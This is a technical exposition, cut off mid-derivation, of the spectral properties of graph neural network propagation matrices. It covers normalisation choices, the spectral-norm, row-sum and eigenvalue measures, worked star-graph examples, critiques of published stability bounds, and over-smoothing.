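# Spectral properties of graph propagation operators and the robustness of graph neural networks

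## Graph neural networks and their propagation matrices

A graph neural network is a machine-learning model whose input is a graph, which consists of objects (nodes) and links between pairs of them (edges). The nodes may be scientific papers linked by citations, or atoms linked by chemical bonds. Each node has a list of numbers, called its features, which for a paper might record the words it contains. An ordinary neural network can predict a paper's subject from that paper's words, while a graph neural network also uses the words of neighbouring papers. In every layer, it replaces each node's numbers with a weighted combination of the node's own numbers and its neighbours'.

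The weights of that mixture form the propagation matrix P, also called the graph filter, diffusion matrix or graph shift operator. Because the network multiplies by P once per layer, any tendency of P to enlarge its input compounds with depth. The eigenvalues of P (its spectrum) measure that tendency and appear in theorems about the reliability of such networks. In *Stability and Generalization of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*, Verma and Zhang (2019) proved an upper bound on the gap between a one-layer network's training error and its error on new data. The bound depends on the largest absolute eigenvalue of P. How well such bounds predict a real network's behavior when someone alters its input or graph is a separate question.

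Message-passing networks, which move information only along edges, are still competitive. *A Living Leaderboard for Graph Machine Learning* (Ritzert, 2026) collected 27,723 results from 885 papers and counted which type of model had the best score on each dataset. Message-passing networks held 47.2 per cent of the top places, and graph transformers, the main alternative, held 39.1 per cent.

### From a graph to matrices

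For a graph with nodes numbered 1 to n, the adjacency matrix A is an n × n matrix with a 1 in row i and column j if an edge joins nodes i and j, and a 0 otherwise. If edges have different strengths, the strengths replace the 1s. When edges have no direction, A is symmetric. The degree of a node is its number of neighbours, and the degree matrix D has the degrees on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The feature matrix X has one row per node and one column per feature.

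The graph Laplacian is L = D − A. Applied to a list of node values x, it gives each node i the sum of x_i − x_j over its neighbours j, which measures how far the node's value is from its neighbours' values. Many papers write P as a function of L, so the Laplacian appears even in descriptions of models that never compute it.

For a path of three nodes, with edges 1–2 and 2–3, the matrices are:

```
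A =  0  1  0      D =  1  0  0      L =  1 -1  0
     1  0  1           0  2  0          -1  2 -1
     0  1  0           0  0  1           0 -1  1
```

### One layer

A graph convolution layer turns a matrix H of node features into a new matrix H':

H' = σ(P H W)

H is X in the first layer and the previous layer's output in every later layer. Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, built their model from layers of this form. Yang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Deeper Insights into Deep Graph Convolutional Networks*, analysed deep stacks of these layers for a general P.

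Row i of PH is a weighted sum of the rows of H that belong to node i and its neighbours, so P combines features across nodes. The matrix W maps each node's feature vector to a new one, possibly of a different length, and is the same for every node. Training adjusts W but not P. The activation σ is a fixed nonlinear function applied to each entry, often the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Without σ, K layers would reduce to one multiplication by P^K and one by a single weight matrix.

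On the three-node path with P = A + I, where I is the identity matrix, each node adds its neighbours' features to its own. In this example, the nodes have two features each, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (2, 0), and W computes the first feature minus twice the second.

```
P =  1  1  0     X =  1  0     PX =  1  1     PXW =  -1     H' =  0
     1  1  1          0  1           3  1             1           1
     0  1  1          2  0           2  1             0           0
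```

Node 2 has collected a first feature of 3 from its two neighbours, and it is the only node with a positive value after weighting. Node 1's result depends on node 2 but not on node 3, which is two steps away. A second layer would make it depend on node 3 as well, and K layers let a node's output depend on every node within K steps.

### The matrices in use

Most models and theorems in this field use one of a few choices for P. In the table, d_i is the degree of node i, not counting any self-loop (an edge from a node to itself).

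| Propagation matrix | Weight node i gives to neighbour j | Weight node i gives to itself |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 |
| A + I | 1 | 1 |
| D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), symmetric normalisation | 1/√(d_i d_j) | 0 |
| D^(−1) A, random-walk normalisation | 1/d_i | 0 |
| D̃^(−1/2) (A + I) D̃^(−1/2), with D̃ = D + I | 1/√((d_i+1)(d_j+1)) | 1/(d_i+1) |

Random-walk normalisation takes a plain average over each node's neighbours. The weights in row i add up to one, and each is the probability that a random walker at node i steps to that neighbour. Symmetric normalisation scales each edge's weight according to the degrees of the nodes at both ends, so a link to a very well-connected node counts for less. Unlike random-walk normalisation, it keeps the matrix symmetric.

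The last row is the matrix of Kipf and Welling's graph convolutional network (GCN). They first derived I + D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), which normalises the edges and then adds each node's own features at full weight. They worried that repeated multiplication by this matrix would make values explode or vanish in a deep network, so they added the self-loops first and normalised afterwards, which they called the renormalisation trick. In their two-layer tests, the trick raised accuracy from 79.2 to 81.5 per cent on the citation dataset Cora and by one to two points on two other datasets.

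A GCN adds the identity before normalising, which gives a different matrix from adding it afterwards, and readers of the theory can easily confuse the two. Verma and Zhang, and also Yang and colleagues, list D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2) + I and D^(−1) A + I among the common filters, and both of these add the identity after normalising. Node 1, at the end of the three-node path, keeps its own features with weight 1 under either filter and with weight 1/2 in a GCN. In the earlier example, the GCN matrix gives outputs of 0, 0.56 and 0.18 instead of 0, 1 and 0.

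### GCN, GIN and GraphSAGE

The graph isomorphism network (GIN), introduced by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2018) in *How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?*, does not normalise its propagation matrix. Each layer adds the sum of the neighbours' features to (1 + ε) times the node's own features, then applies a small neural network instead of the single matrix W. The propagation matrix is therefore A + (1 + ε)I. Setting ε = 0, which did slightly better in their tests, gives A + I.

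They chose summing because averages lose information. Suppose every node has the same features. A node with two neighbours and a node with three then compute the same average but different sums, so an averaging network cannot tell them apart. On a dataset of Reddit discussion threads in which all nodes had identical features, the summing network classified 92.4 per cent of threads correctly and the averaging network 50.0 per cent, no better than chance. The disadvantage largely disappears when features are varied and seldom repeat, and Xu and colleagues suggest this explains why averaging has done well on text-rich citation graphs. More elaborate designs have since surpassed both, but according to *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026), a survey, none has replaced the plain sum in routine use.

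Summing over neighbours preserves degree information, and for the same reason the entries of PH and the eigenvalues of P can grow with the number of neighbours. Normalising by degree limits this growth but discards some structural information that the network might have needed.

GraphSAGE, from Hamilton, Ying and Leskovec (2017), in *Inductive Representation Learning on Large Graphs*, fits the layer equation less neatly. In its mean version, a node averages its neighbours' features and sets the result beside its own features instead of blending the two. A weight matrix then acts on the doubled list. Splitting that matrix into two halves gives

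H' = σ(H W₁ + D^(−1) A H W₂),

so there are two propagation matrices, the identity for the node itself and D^(−1) A for its neighbours, as *Machine Learning on Graphs* (2020) also presents it. Two further details separate the working model from this formula. To keep the cost of large graphs fixed, GraphSAGE averages over a random sample of neighbours (25 in one layer and 10 in the other, in the original experiments), and it rescales each node's output to length one. Hamilton and colleagues also tried a version that takes the largest value among the neighbours, and Xu and colleagues use the name GraphSAGE for that one. Taking a maximum is not multiplication by a matrix, so results about the eigenvalues of P do not cover it directly.

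### Patterns that propagation only rescales

When P = A, propagation replaces each node's value with the sum of its neighbours' values. If the three nodes of the path start with values 1, √2 and 1, the end nodes each receive √2 and the middle node receives 1 + 1 = 2. The new values, √2, 2 and √2, are the old ones multiplied by √2. A pattern of values that the matrix only rescales is an eigenvector of the matrix, and the scaling factor is its eigenvalue.

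The path has two more such patterns. The values 1, 0 and −1 cancel at the middle node and all become 0 after one step, so their eigenvalue is 0. The values 1, −1.41 and 1 change sign and grow by a factor of 1.41, so their eigenvalue is −1.41. Any set of values on the three nodes is a sum of multiples of these three patterns, and propagation rescales each pattern separately. Ten multiplications by A enlarge the first pattern, whose eigenvalue is 1.41, 32-fold.

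Growth depends on the largest absolute eigenvalue, here 1.41, because a negative eigenvalue flips a pattern's sign but scales its size as much as a positive one of the same magnitude. If P is symmetric, this value is also the most that one multiplication can stretch any input. For an asymmetric P such as D^(−1) A, the maximum stretch is the largest singular value, which can exceed the largest absolute eigenvalue.

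### Classifying nodes and classifying graphs

In node classification, there is usually one large graph in which some nodes have known labels, and the task is to label the rest. The last layer's output for each node gives the prediction for that node. In graph classification, each sample is a whole graph with a single label. The network computes a vector for every node, and a readout step, such as summing, combines these vectors into one vector (an embedding) for the graph. Each sample has its own P, and the samples differ in size.

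Five datasets recur in experiments on spectral bounds and robustness. Kipf and Welling give the sizes listed below for the citation networks, and *No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025), a study of graph-learning datasets, gives those for the other two.

| Dataset | Task | Graphs | Nodes | Classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | node classification | 1 | 2,708 | 7 |
| Citeseer | node classification | 1 | 3,327 | 6 |
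| Pubmed | node classification | 1 | 19,717 | 3 |
| MUTAG | graph classification | 188 | 17.93 on average | 2 |
| ENZYMES | graph classification | 600 | 32.63 on average | 6 |

In Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, nodes are documents, edges are citations treated as two-way links, and features record the words of each document. The usual training set has only 20 labelled documents per class, or 140 in total for Cora. MUTAG consists of small molecules, sorted by whether they cause mutations in a bacterium. ENZYMES consists of proteins. *TUDataset* (Morris, Kriege and colleagues, 2020) describes its nodes as structural elements such as helices or sheets, its edges as links between elements that are close along the amino-acid chain or in space, and its six classes as types of chemical reaction.

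These datasets are old and small, so results on them need some care. Xu and colleagues point out that a validation set for MUTAG would hold 18 molecules, so classifying one more or one fewer correctly would change the accuracy by over five points. Ritzert found that papers now use the collection containing MUTAG and ENZYMES less often. Pubmed is also a weak test of graph methods because its graph adds relatively little to accuracy. When Kipf and Welling removed P and classified each document from its own words, accuracy fell from 81.5 to 55.1 per cent on Cora but only from 79.0 to 71.4 on Pubmed. On Ritzert's evidence, graph-based methods do no better on Pubmed than the best results others have since obtained without the graph. A model that ignores edges is unaffected by changes to them, so on Pubmed it is a strong and very simple baseline for any graph network meant to be robust to such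 changes.

### Changing features and changing edges

Editing the words of a document changes the feature matrix X but not the propagation matrix P. The change then spreads along the existing edges. In the worked example with P = A + I, raising node 3's first feature from 2 to 3 changes the outputs from 0, 1, 0 to 0, 2, 1. The output of node 1 stays at 0 because the change does not reach it.

Adding or removing a citation changes P itself. With the original features, joining nodes 1 and 3 makes every node a neighbour of every other, and all three outputs become 1. In a GCN, the new edge also changes the weights of the existing edges. Node 1 now has two neighbours instead of one, so the weight on its edge to node 2 drops from 0.41 to 0.33.

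Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) study this second kind of change in a trained network in *On the Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks*. They hold the weights W fixed, replace P with the matrix P' of the altered graph, and measure how much the output changes. Before weights and activations are applied, the difference is (P − P')X. In a six-node example with P = L, they delete an edge between nodes with values 0.3 and 0.6 and add one between nodes with values 0.9 and 0.7. The deletion shifts the output by 0.3 at each end of the edge, the addition shifts it by 0.2 at each end, and the squares of these four shifts add up to 0.26. If the two nodes of each edge had held equal values, the same edits would not have changed the output.

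## Three ways to measure the size of a propagation matrix

In the six-node example above, the two edge edits change the output by a Euclidean length of 0.51 (the square root of the sum of the squared shifts), and the largest shift at any single node is 0.3. Each way of calculating size gives a measure of how much a matrix P can enlarge a change. A third measure, the largest absolute eigenvalue of P, describes growth over repeated multiplication by P. The three measures are equal on some graphs but can differ several-fold on a graph with one well-connected node.

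### What each measure bounds

The largest absolute eigenvalue, ρ(P), sets the long-run growth rate under repeated multiplication by P. The k-th root of the largest factor by which P^k can stretch a vector approaches ρ(P) as k increases. If ρ(P) is below 1, repeated multiplication eventually shrinks every vector toward zero, and if it is above 1, some vectors grow without limit. But ρ(P) does not limit how much the first few multiplications can stretch a vector, and most graph neural networks have only a few layers.

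The spectral norm bounds a single multiplication. It is the largest possible ratio of output length to input length:

‖P‖ = max |Px| / |x|, where |x| = √(x_1² + … + x_n²)

The spectral norm ‖P‖ is the largest singular value of P, which is the square root of the largest eigenvalue of PᵀP. If the node features change by Δ, the propagated features change by PΔ, and the length of PΔ is at most ‖P‖ times the length of Δ.

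The maximum row sum bounds the change at the worst single node:

‖P‖_∞ = max over nodes i of Σ_j |P_ij|

If each node's value changes by at most ε, each propagated value changes by at most ‖P‖_∞ · ε. With non-negative weights, a node reaches that limit when it has the largest row sum and all its neighbours' values change by ε in the same direction. The bound also holds when each node has a feature vector and ε limits the length of the change to each vector.

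The eigenvalue measure ρ(P) never exceeds either norm, because P scales an eigenvector by exactly the size of its eigenvalue. For a symmetric matrix, ρ(P) and ‖P‖ are equal because the eigenvectors are perpendicular. The squared length of a combination of eigenvectors is then the sum of the squared lengths of its parts, so P cannot stretch the combination by more than it stretches the most-stretched part. The maximum row sum can still be larger. For the adjacency matrix of the three-node path, the three measures are 1.41, 1.41 and 2. When every node has the same degree d, all three measures equal d for the adjacency matrix and 1 after either kind of normalisation.

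ρ(P) and ‖P‖ are also equal for normal matrices, which give the same product when multiplied by their conjugate transpose in either order. *Spectral Methods in Complex Systems* (2025) distinguishes normal matrices, for which the largest absolute eigenvalue alone determines growth and decay, from non-normal matrices, which can produce temporary growth even when all their eigenvalues indicate decay.

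A directed graph with two nodes shows how far apart the measures can be. Suppose node 1 receives five times node 2's value and node 2 receives nothing:

```
P =  0  5
     0  0
```

Both eigenvalues are 0 because a second multiplication turns any input into zeros, but the first multiplication can enlarge an input fivefold. The eigenvalues are also sensitive to small edits. Adding a weight of 0.05 in the opposite direction moves them from 0 to 0.5 and −0.5, a change ten times the size of the edit. If P were symmetric, an edit with spectral norm 0.05 could not move any eigenvalue by more than 0.05.

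### A star with one hub and nine leaves

The measures can also differ on undirected graphs. One example is a star graph in which a hub has edges to nine leaves and there are no other edges or self-loops.

With P = A, the vector with 3 at the hub and 1 at each leaf is an eigenvector. Multiplying it by P gives 9 at the hub and 3 at each leaf, which triples every value. The largest absolute eigenvalue and the spectral norm are both 3. The maximum row sum is 9, because the hub's row contains nine ones. Ju, Li and colleagues (2023) proved in *Generalization in Graph Neural Networks* that the spectral norm of an adjacency matrix lies between √d_max and d_max, where d_max is the largest degree. Stars attain the lower bound, and complete graphs, in which every pair of nodes has an edge, attain the upper bound.

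Symmetric normalisation gives every edge of the star a weight of 1/√(9 × 1) = 1/3. The same pattern of 3 at the hub and 1 at the leaves is now unchanged, and the spectral norm is 1. The hub's row sums to 9 × 1/3 = 3. If all ten nodes start with the value 1, the hub ends with 3 and each leaf with 1/3. The Euclidean length stays at √10 even though the hub's value triples.

With random-walk normalisation, the hub takes the average of the leaves and each leaf copies the hub. Every row sums to 1, so no value can exceed the largest value in the input. The largest absolute eigenvalue is also 1. But if the hub starts with 1 and the leaves with 0, all nine leaves end with 1. Each node's value changes by only 1, but the length of the vector of values combines all nine leaves and grows from 1 to √9 = 3, so the spectral norm is 3.

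| Matrix on the star | Largest absolute eigenvalue | Spectral norm | Maximum row sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| Symmetric normalisation | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Random-walk normalisation | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| D^(−1) A + I | 2 | 3.33 | 2 |
| GCN matrix, with self-loops | 1 | 1 | 2.11 |

The two normalised matrices look equally safe if we compare only their eigenvalues. But the symmetric matrix is three times smaller by spectral norm, while the random-walk matrix is three times smaller by maximum row sum. For a matrix on ten nodes, these two norms can differ by a factor of at most √10, or about 3.16, so the star's factor of 3 is close to the maximum.

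The choice of norm has affected published theory. *A PAC-Bayesian Approach to Generalization Bounds for Graph Neural Networks* (2020) contains a lemma that bounds the GCN matrix's spectral norm by 1 and its maximum row sum by √(d_max + 1). Ju and colleagues point out that the analysis built on this lemma uses the row-sum bound, which on a star grows in proportion to the square root of the number of nodes. Their own bound uses the spectral norm instead. *Learning Theory Can (Sometimes) Explain Generalisation in Graph Neural Networks* (2021) gives a tighter bound on the maximum row sum, √((d_max + 1)/(d_min + 1)), where d_min is the smallest degree. For the nine-leaf star, the two row-sum bounds are 3.16 and 2.24, and the true value is 2.11.

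### A limit on random-walk averaging

On the star, the spectral norms of P, P², P³ and P⁴ are 3, 1, 3 and 1. Four random-walk layers therefore cannot stretch an input, although the spectral norm of P alone would allow a factor of 3⁴ = 81. Suppose the input is nonzero only at the hub. After one multiplication, the nine leaves hold the hub's old value. After the next, the hub takes their average and recovers that value, while the leaves return to 0.

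Every undirected graph without isolated nodes has a similar limit. Let S = D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2) be the symmetrically normalised matrix. Then

P = D^(−1) A = D^(−1/2) S D^(1/2).

In a product of several copies of P, each D^(1/2) meets a D^(−1/2) and cancels it, which leaves

P^k = D^(−1/2) S^k D^(1/2).

The spectral norm of a product is at most the product of the spectral norms. The matrix D^(1/2) is diagonal and its largest entry is √d_max, so it stretches a vector by at most √d_max. Likewise, D^(−1/2) stretches by at most 1/√d_min. Ju and colleagues prove that S has a spectral norm of at most 1. Therefore, for every k,

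‖P^k‖ ≤ √(d_max / d_min).

For the star, the right-hand side is √(9/1) = 3, and the odd powers of P attain it. The identity also shows that P and S have the same eigenvalues. If v is an eigenvector of S, then D^(−1/2) v is an eigenvector of P with the same eigenvalue.

The factor √(d_max/d_min) comes from measuring vectors by ordinary Euclidean length. We can instead weight each node's squared value by its degree, which gives the length |x|_D = √(d_1 x_1² + … + d_n x_n²). In the star, a value of 1 at the hub then has length 3, and so does a value of 1 at all nine leaves. Under this measure, P never lengthens any vector. *Improved Analysis of Higher Order Random Walks and Applications* (2020) states the underlying fact in terms of Markov chains: the random-walk matrix of an undirected graph is self-adjoint, the equivalent of symmetric, when the inner product weights nodes by degree.

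The argument also holds for a network with weights and activations. Suppose the layers are σ(PHW) with P = D^(−1) A, and consider the degree-weighted length of the difference between two inputs as they pass through the network. Multiplying by P does not increase this length, and multiplying by W scales it by at most the spectral norm of W. An activation such as ReLU does not increase it either, because it never moves two numbers further apart. The degrees affect the bound only through the conversions between ordinary and weighted length at the input and output, so the graph contributes a single factor of √(d_max/d_min) to the bound for the whole network, regardless of the number of layers.

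Reversing the identity gives S^k = D^(1/2) P^k D^(−1/2). Since the rows of P^k sum to 1, the maximum row sum of S^k is also at most √(d_max/d_min). Symmetric normalisation therefore never increases total length at any depth, but it can enlarge the value at a hub by up to this factor. Random-walk normalisation never increases the largest absolute value at any node, but it can enlarge total length by up to the same factor.

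For matrices in general, the corresponding bound can be much weaker. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) shows that, for any diagonalisable matrix J, the spectral norm of J^t is at most κ · ρ(J)^t. Here κ is ‖V‖ · ‖V^(−1)‖, the condition number of the matrix V whose columns are the eigenvectors. It equals 1 when the eigenvectors are perpendicular and have length one, and it grows as they become closer to parallel. For the random-walk matrix, the eigenvectors D^(−1/2) v give a κ of at most √(d_max/d_min). In the paper's example, κ is 1,000 and the largest absolute eigenvalue is 0.99. The bound then allows temporary growth for about 700 steps, although one would expect steady decay from the eigenvalues alone.

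The limit for random walks also depends on edges being undirected. In a transformer that reads text from left to right, each attention matrix has rows that sum to 1, like D^(−1) A, but each word draws only on itself and earlier words, so the matrix is triangular and has no symmetric counterpart of this kind. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (2026) argues that eigenvalues are therefore a poor guide to such matrices, because they govern only what happens as the number of multiplications goes to infinity, and a network has finitely many layers. The same caution applies to graph networks on directed graphs, such as citation graphs that keep the direction of each citation.

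### Measured norms on citation graphs

The hubs in citation graphs have a measurable effect. Yang and colleagues computed the spectral norms of the GCN matrix and of D^(−1) A + I.

| Dataset | GCN matrix | D^(−1) A + I | Ceiling on the eigenvalues of D^(−1) A + I |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 1 | 4.746 | 2 |
| Citeseer | 1 | 4.690 | 2 |
| Pubmed | 1 | 7.131 | 2 |

The ceiling of 2 follows from the identity above. D^(−1) A has the same eigenvalues as S, which lie between −1 and 1, and adding I raises each of them by 1. The spectral norm of D^(−1) A + I has no such ceiling, because for a star with ℓ leaves it equals √ℓ + 1/√ℓ. The measured norms match those of single stars with about 20 leaves for Cora and Citeseer and 49 for Pubmed.

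A small part of a graph can produce a large norm. If one node has the value 1 and all others have 0, each neighbour i receives 1/d_i from the averaging step, so neighbours with few links receive the most. One widely cited paper whose neighbours have almost no other links can therefore raise the norm of the entire matrix. The number of nodes matters less. Citeseer has more nodes than Cora but a slightly smaller norm, and any graph whose nodes all have the same degree has a norm of exactly 2, regardless of its size.

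Yang and colleagues nevertheless describe D^(−1) A + I as bounded independently of graph size, as Verma and Zhang did before them. Both papers define the quantity correctly in their theorems. Verma and Zhang note that the largest absolute eigenvalue is the right quantity only for a symmetric or normal filter and that other filters need the largest singular value, and Yang and colleagues define their constant in the same way. But when they apply the theorems to the random-walk filter, both papers argue from its eigenvalues. These are bounded, but the filter is asymmetric and its largest singular value is not bounded. (Verma and Zhang also give the range of the eigenvalues of D^(−1) A as 0 to 2, which is the range after adding I.) The difference is large in practice because these bounds on training raise the constant to a high power. Ju and colleagues avoid the problem by leaving the spectral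 norm of D^(−1) A as an explicit factor in their result for GraphSAGE.

Verma and Zhang's conclusion still holds for their one-layer network under a different measure. Their proof needs a limit on the weighted sum of features that reaches any one node. If no node's features are longer than 1, that sum is at most the maximum row sum, which is 2 for D^(−1) A + I on every graph without isolated nodes. The sum is also at most 2 under their own assumption, that the features across a node's neighbourhood have a combined length of 1. For the symmetric filter S + I, the choice of assumption matters. The limit is still 2 if the combined length is 1, but if every node in the star has a feature of 1, the hub receives 3 from its leaves and 1 from itself, for a total of 4.

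The repair is harder for Yang and colleagues because their proof tracks the total length of the features through every layer. Their theorem still holds, as does their conclusion about symmetric filters, but for D^(−1) A + I it gives no bound independent of graph size. Finding out whether such a bound exists would require redoing the proof with per-node or degree-weighted lengths.

*SAGE* (2026), which describes a graph-based memory for AI agents and is unrelated to GraphSAGE, uses a norm that suits its propagation matrix. It assumes that the weights are non-negative and each row sums to 1, and it measures a change in the features by the node whose vector moves furthest. The bound on one propagation step therefore does not increase with the number of neighbours a node has, even for hubs.

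### Which measure suits which question

A prediction for one document depends on the values at one node, so the row sum is the natural measure when every input may change slightly and a single output matters. The spectral norm is suited to a limited total change spread over many nodes. The table gives each measure for the two normalised matrices without self-loops, on an undirected graph where every node has at least one neighbour.

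| Question | Measure | Symmetric normalisation | Random-walk normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do values grow or die out after very many multiplications? | Largest absolute eigenvalue of P | 1 | 1 |
| How much can one multiplication increase the total Euclidean length of a change? | Spectral norm of P | 1 | at most √(d_max/d_min) |
| How much can k multiplications increase it? | Spectral norm of P^k | 1 | at most √(d_max/d_min) |
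| How far can the worst single node move if every input moves by at most 1? | Maximum row sum of P | at most √(d_max/d_min) | 1 |

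## How normalisation sets the largest eigenvalue

Both normalised matrices in the table above have a largest absolute eigenvalue of exactly 1 on every undirected graph without isolated nodes. The largest eigenvalue of the adjacency matrix depends on the node degrees. Short proofs give the range for each matrix and also show a drawback of normalising. When the largest eigenvalue is 1 and the others are smaller, every layer shrinks the differences between nodes.

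### The adjacency matrix and the Laplacian

For a symmetric matrix M and any nonzero vector x, the ratio xᵀMx / xᵀx lies between the smallest and largest eigenvalues of M, so every x gives a lower bound on the largest eigenvalue. If M is the adjacency matrix A and x is all ones, the numerator is the sum of all degrees and the denominator is n, so the largest eigenvalue is at least the average degree. The online introduction *Spectral Graph Theory* gives this proof. Lecture notes from the Weizmann Institute include a stronger version as an exercise, in which the largest eigenvalue is at least the average degree of every subgraph. This follows from setting x to one on the subgraph's nodes and zero elsewhere. If twenty nodes all link to one another, for example, the largest eigenvalue is at least 19, however sparse the rest of the graph is.

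The same ratio gives the lower bound of √d_max stated earlier. Let x be √d_max at the node with the most neighbours, 1 at each neighbour and 0 elsewhere. The numerator is at least 2·d_max·√d_max and the denominator is 2·d_max, so the largest eigenvalue is at least √d_max. The upper bound, d_max, is the maximum row sum. In a large random graph where every pair of nodes has the same chance of an edge, the largest eigenvalue is close to the larger of its two lower bounds, which are the average degree and √d_max.

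Verma and Zhang describe the spectrum of A as growing up to the order of the number of nodes, n. The largest eigenvalue is n − 1 for a complete graph, but 2 for a ring of any length. It can keep growing with the graph only if the degrees grow too, as they often do when a network gains hubs. For the Laplacian L, the largest eigenvalue lies between d_max + 1 and 2·d_max, according to *Bounding the largest eigenvalue of trees in terms of the largest vertex degree* (2003).

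### Why degree normalisation gives exactly 1

Let S = D^(−1/2) A D^(−1/2), take any vector x, and set y_i = x_i/√d_i. Expanding the squares gives

Σ over edges (y_i − y_j)² = Σ_i d_i y_i² − 2 Σ over edges y_i y_j = |x|² − xᵀSx.

The left side cannot be negative, so xᵀSx is at most |x|² and no eigenvalue of S exceeds 1. The same calculation with plus signs gives

Σ over edges (y_i + y_j)² = |x|² + xᵀSx,

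so no eigenvalue is below −1.

The two sums also show when S reaches these limits. The first sum is zero if y has the same value at both ends of every edge, so x_i is proportional to √d_i within each connected component. S therefore always has the eigenvalue 1, once for each component. The second sum is zero if y changes sign along every edge. This is possible only if some component is bipartite, meaning that its nodes split into two groups with edges only between them. The normalised Laplacian I − S has eigenvalues from 0 to 2. In *Bipartite and neighborhood graphs and the spectrum of the normalized graph Laplacian*, Bauer and Jost use its largest eigenvalue to measure how close a graph is to being bipartite.

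Self-loops rule out the eigenvalue −1. In the GCN matrix, each node is also its own neighbour, so y_i = x_i/√(d_i + 1). The difference sum does not change, because a self-loop adds (y_i − y_i)² = 0, but the second sum gains 2y_i² for every node and can no longer be zero. *Graph Neural Networks Exponentially Lose Expressive Power for Node Classification* (Oono and Suzuki, 2019) states that the top eigenvalue is exactly 1, with eigenvector entries √(d_i + 1) on each connected component, and that all other eigenvalues lie strictly between −1 and 1. On the three-node path, the eigenvalues are 1, 0 and −1 without self-loops and 1, 1/2 and −1/6 with them.

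| Matrix | Range of eigenvalues | Largest absolute eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|
| A | −d_max to d_max | at least √d_max and the average degree |
| L = D − A | 0 to 2·d_max | at least d_max + 1 |
| S or D^(−1) A | −1 to 1 | 1 |
| I − S | 0 to 2 | 2 if a component is bipartite, otherwise less |
| S + I or D^(−1) A + I | 0 to 2 | 2 |
| GCN matrix | above −1, up to 1 | 1 |

The largest eigenvalue of S + I is 2, which explains why Kipf and Welling worried about their first design. Multiplying by S + I ten times enlarges the leading pattern 1,024-fold on every graph, whereas multiplying by the GCN matrix leaves it unchanged.

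### Dividing by a single number

Dividing A by its largest eigenvalue also gives a largest eigenvalue of 1. Dividing by d_max takes less computation and keeps both the spectral norm and the maximum row sum at or below 1, but it can shrink values too much. On a star with 100 leaves, the largest eigenvalue becomes 0.1, and three layers shrink every input by a factor of at least 1,000.

In a network trained on one graph, the weight matrix W can absorb this kind of scaling. A layer computes σ(PHW), so dividing P by a constant and multiplying W by the same constant leaves the output unchanged, as well as any bound that multiplies the norms of P and W. The scaling still affects where training starts and how strongly a penalty on large weights acts. W cannot absorb degree normalisation because its factors differ from node to node. Under degree normalisation, a new edge at the largest hub changes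 only the weights of edges at its two endpoints, whereas under division by d_max it changes d_max and therefore the weight of every edge in the graph.

Chebyshev rescaling is used in networks that apply a polynomial of the Laplacian in each layer. ChebNet, introduced by Defferrard, Bresson and Vandergheynst in 2016, replaces L with 2L/λ_max − I, where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of L. This maps the eigenvalues from [0, λ_max] to [−1, 1]. The network then combines Chebyshev polynomials, defined by T_0 = 1, T_1 = z and T_k(z) = 2z·T_(k−1)(z) − T_(k−2)(z). Their absolute values are at most 1 on [−1, 1], so the sum of the absolute coefficients limits how much the filter can enlarge any pattern. The polynomials grow quickly outside this interval. For example, T_10(1.1) is about 42. An estimate of λ_max that is 10 per cent too low can therefore have a large effect on a high-order filter.

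### Operators with adjustable parameters

Instead of choosing among these matrices in advance, a network can learn a mixture of them. Earlier families mix D and A with one parameter: αD + (1 − α)A runs from the adjacency matrix to the degree matrix, and αD + (α − 1)A runs from −A to D. Zhao, Zhang and He (2026), in *Generalized Linear Graph Representation*, use two parameters:

Q = αD + (1 − α − l)A, with α between 0 and 1 and l between 0 and 2.

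Setting α = l = 0 gives A, and α = l = 1 gives the Laplacian. A previous two-parameter family could reach some mixtures only at an infinite parameter value, which is awkward for training by gradient descent. This family reaches them at finite values.

The eigenvalues of Q can grow without limit even though its parameters are bounded. If every node has degree d, the constant vector is an eigenvector with eigenvalue (1 − l)d, whose absolute value grows with d unless l = 1. Across the family, the largest absolute eigenvalue can reach three times the largest degree (at α = 1 and l = 2, on a bipartite graph whose nodes all have the same degree). Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that the spectrum fits neither of the usual intervals. The size of the eigenvalues matters because their bound on how much a change to the graph can affect a layer contains the ninth power of the spectral norm of Q for a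 tenth-order polynomial.

They also show that an edit E to the adjacency matrix moves any eigenvalue of Q by at most (α√n + |1 − α − l|)·‖E‖. For the Laplacian of a graph as large as Pubmed, this bound is 141 for a single new edge. A sharper version in the same paper replaces √n·‖E‖ with the largest change in any node's degree and gives 2, which is the correct maximum.

Zhao and colleagues put Q into eight existing models and tested each on 13 node-classification datasets. Mean accuracy rose in all 104 comparisons, by 0.16 to 15.2 percentage points. The largest gain was for ChebNet on Squirrel, a dataset where linked nodes often belong to different classes. Both versions of each model used the same default settings, so tuning each version separately might narrow the gaps. The tests used intact graphs, so they do not measure robustness to edited edges.

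### Over-smoothing

The second eigenvalue of the GCN matrix on the three-node path is 1/2, with the pattern 1, 0, −1, which is the difference between the two end nodes. Multiplying by the matrix ten times shrinks that difference to about a thousandth, while the leading pattern, proportional to √(d_i + 1), keeps its full size. After enough layers, a node's features depend almost entirely on its degree and its component, an effect called over-smoothing.

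Normalisation makes the effect easy to see, but it is not the only cause. Repeated multiplication by A + I also brings every input closer in direction to the leading eigenvector, even as the values grow. This convergence depends on the ratio between the leading eigenvalue and the rest, and dividing the matrix by a constant does not change that ratio.

Oono and Suzuki extended the argument to networks with weights and ReLU activations. Call the set of feature matrices whose columns are combinations of the leading eigenvectors the leading subspace. Let λ be the largest absolute eigenvalue outside it, and let s be the largest singular value of any layer's weight matrix. Then, after K layers,

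distance to the leading subspace ≤ (sλ)^K × initial distance.

If sλ is below 1, the distance shrinks exponentially. The effects of P and W are simple: P shrinks the part outside the subspace by at least the factor λ, and W enlarges it by at most s. The activation takes more care. Suppose there is one component and one feature column x, and let e be the leading eigenvector with length one. Split x into its positive part p and negative part q, so that x = p − q and ReLU returns p. The squared distance from x to the line through e is

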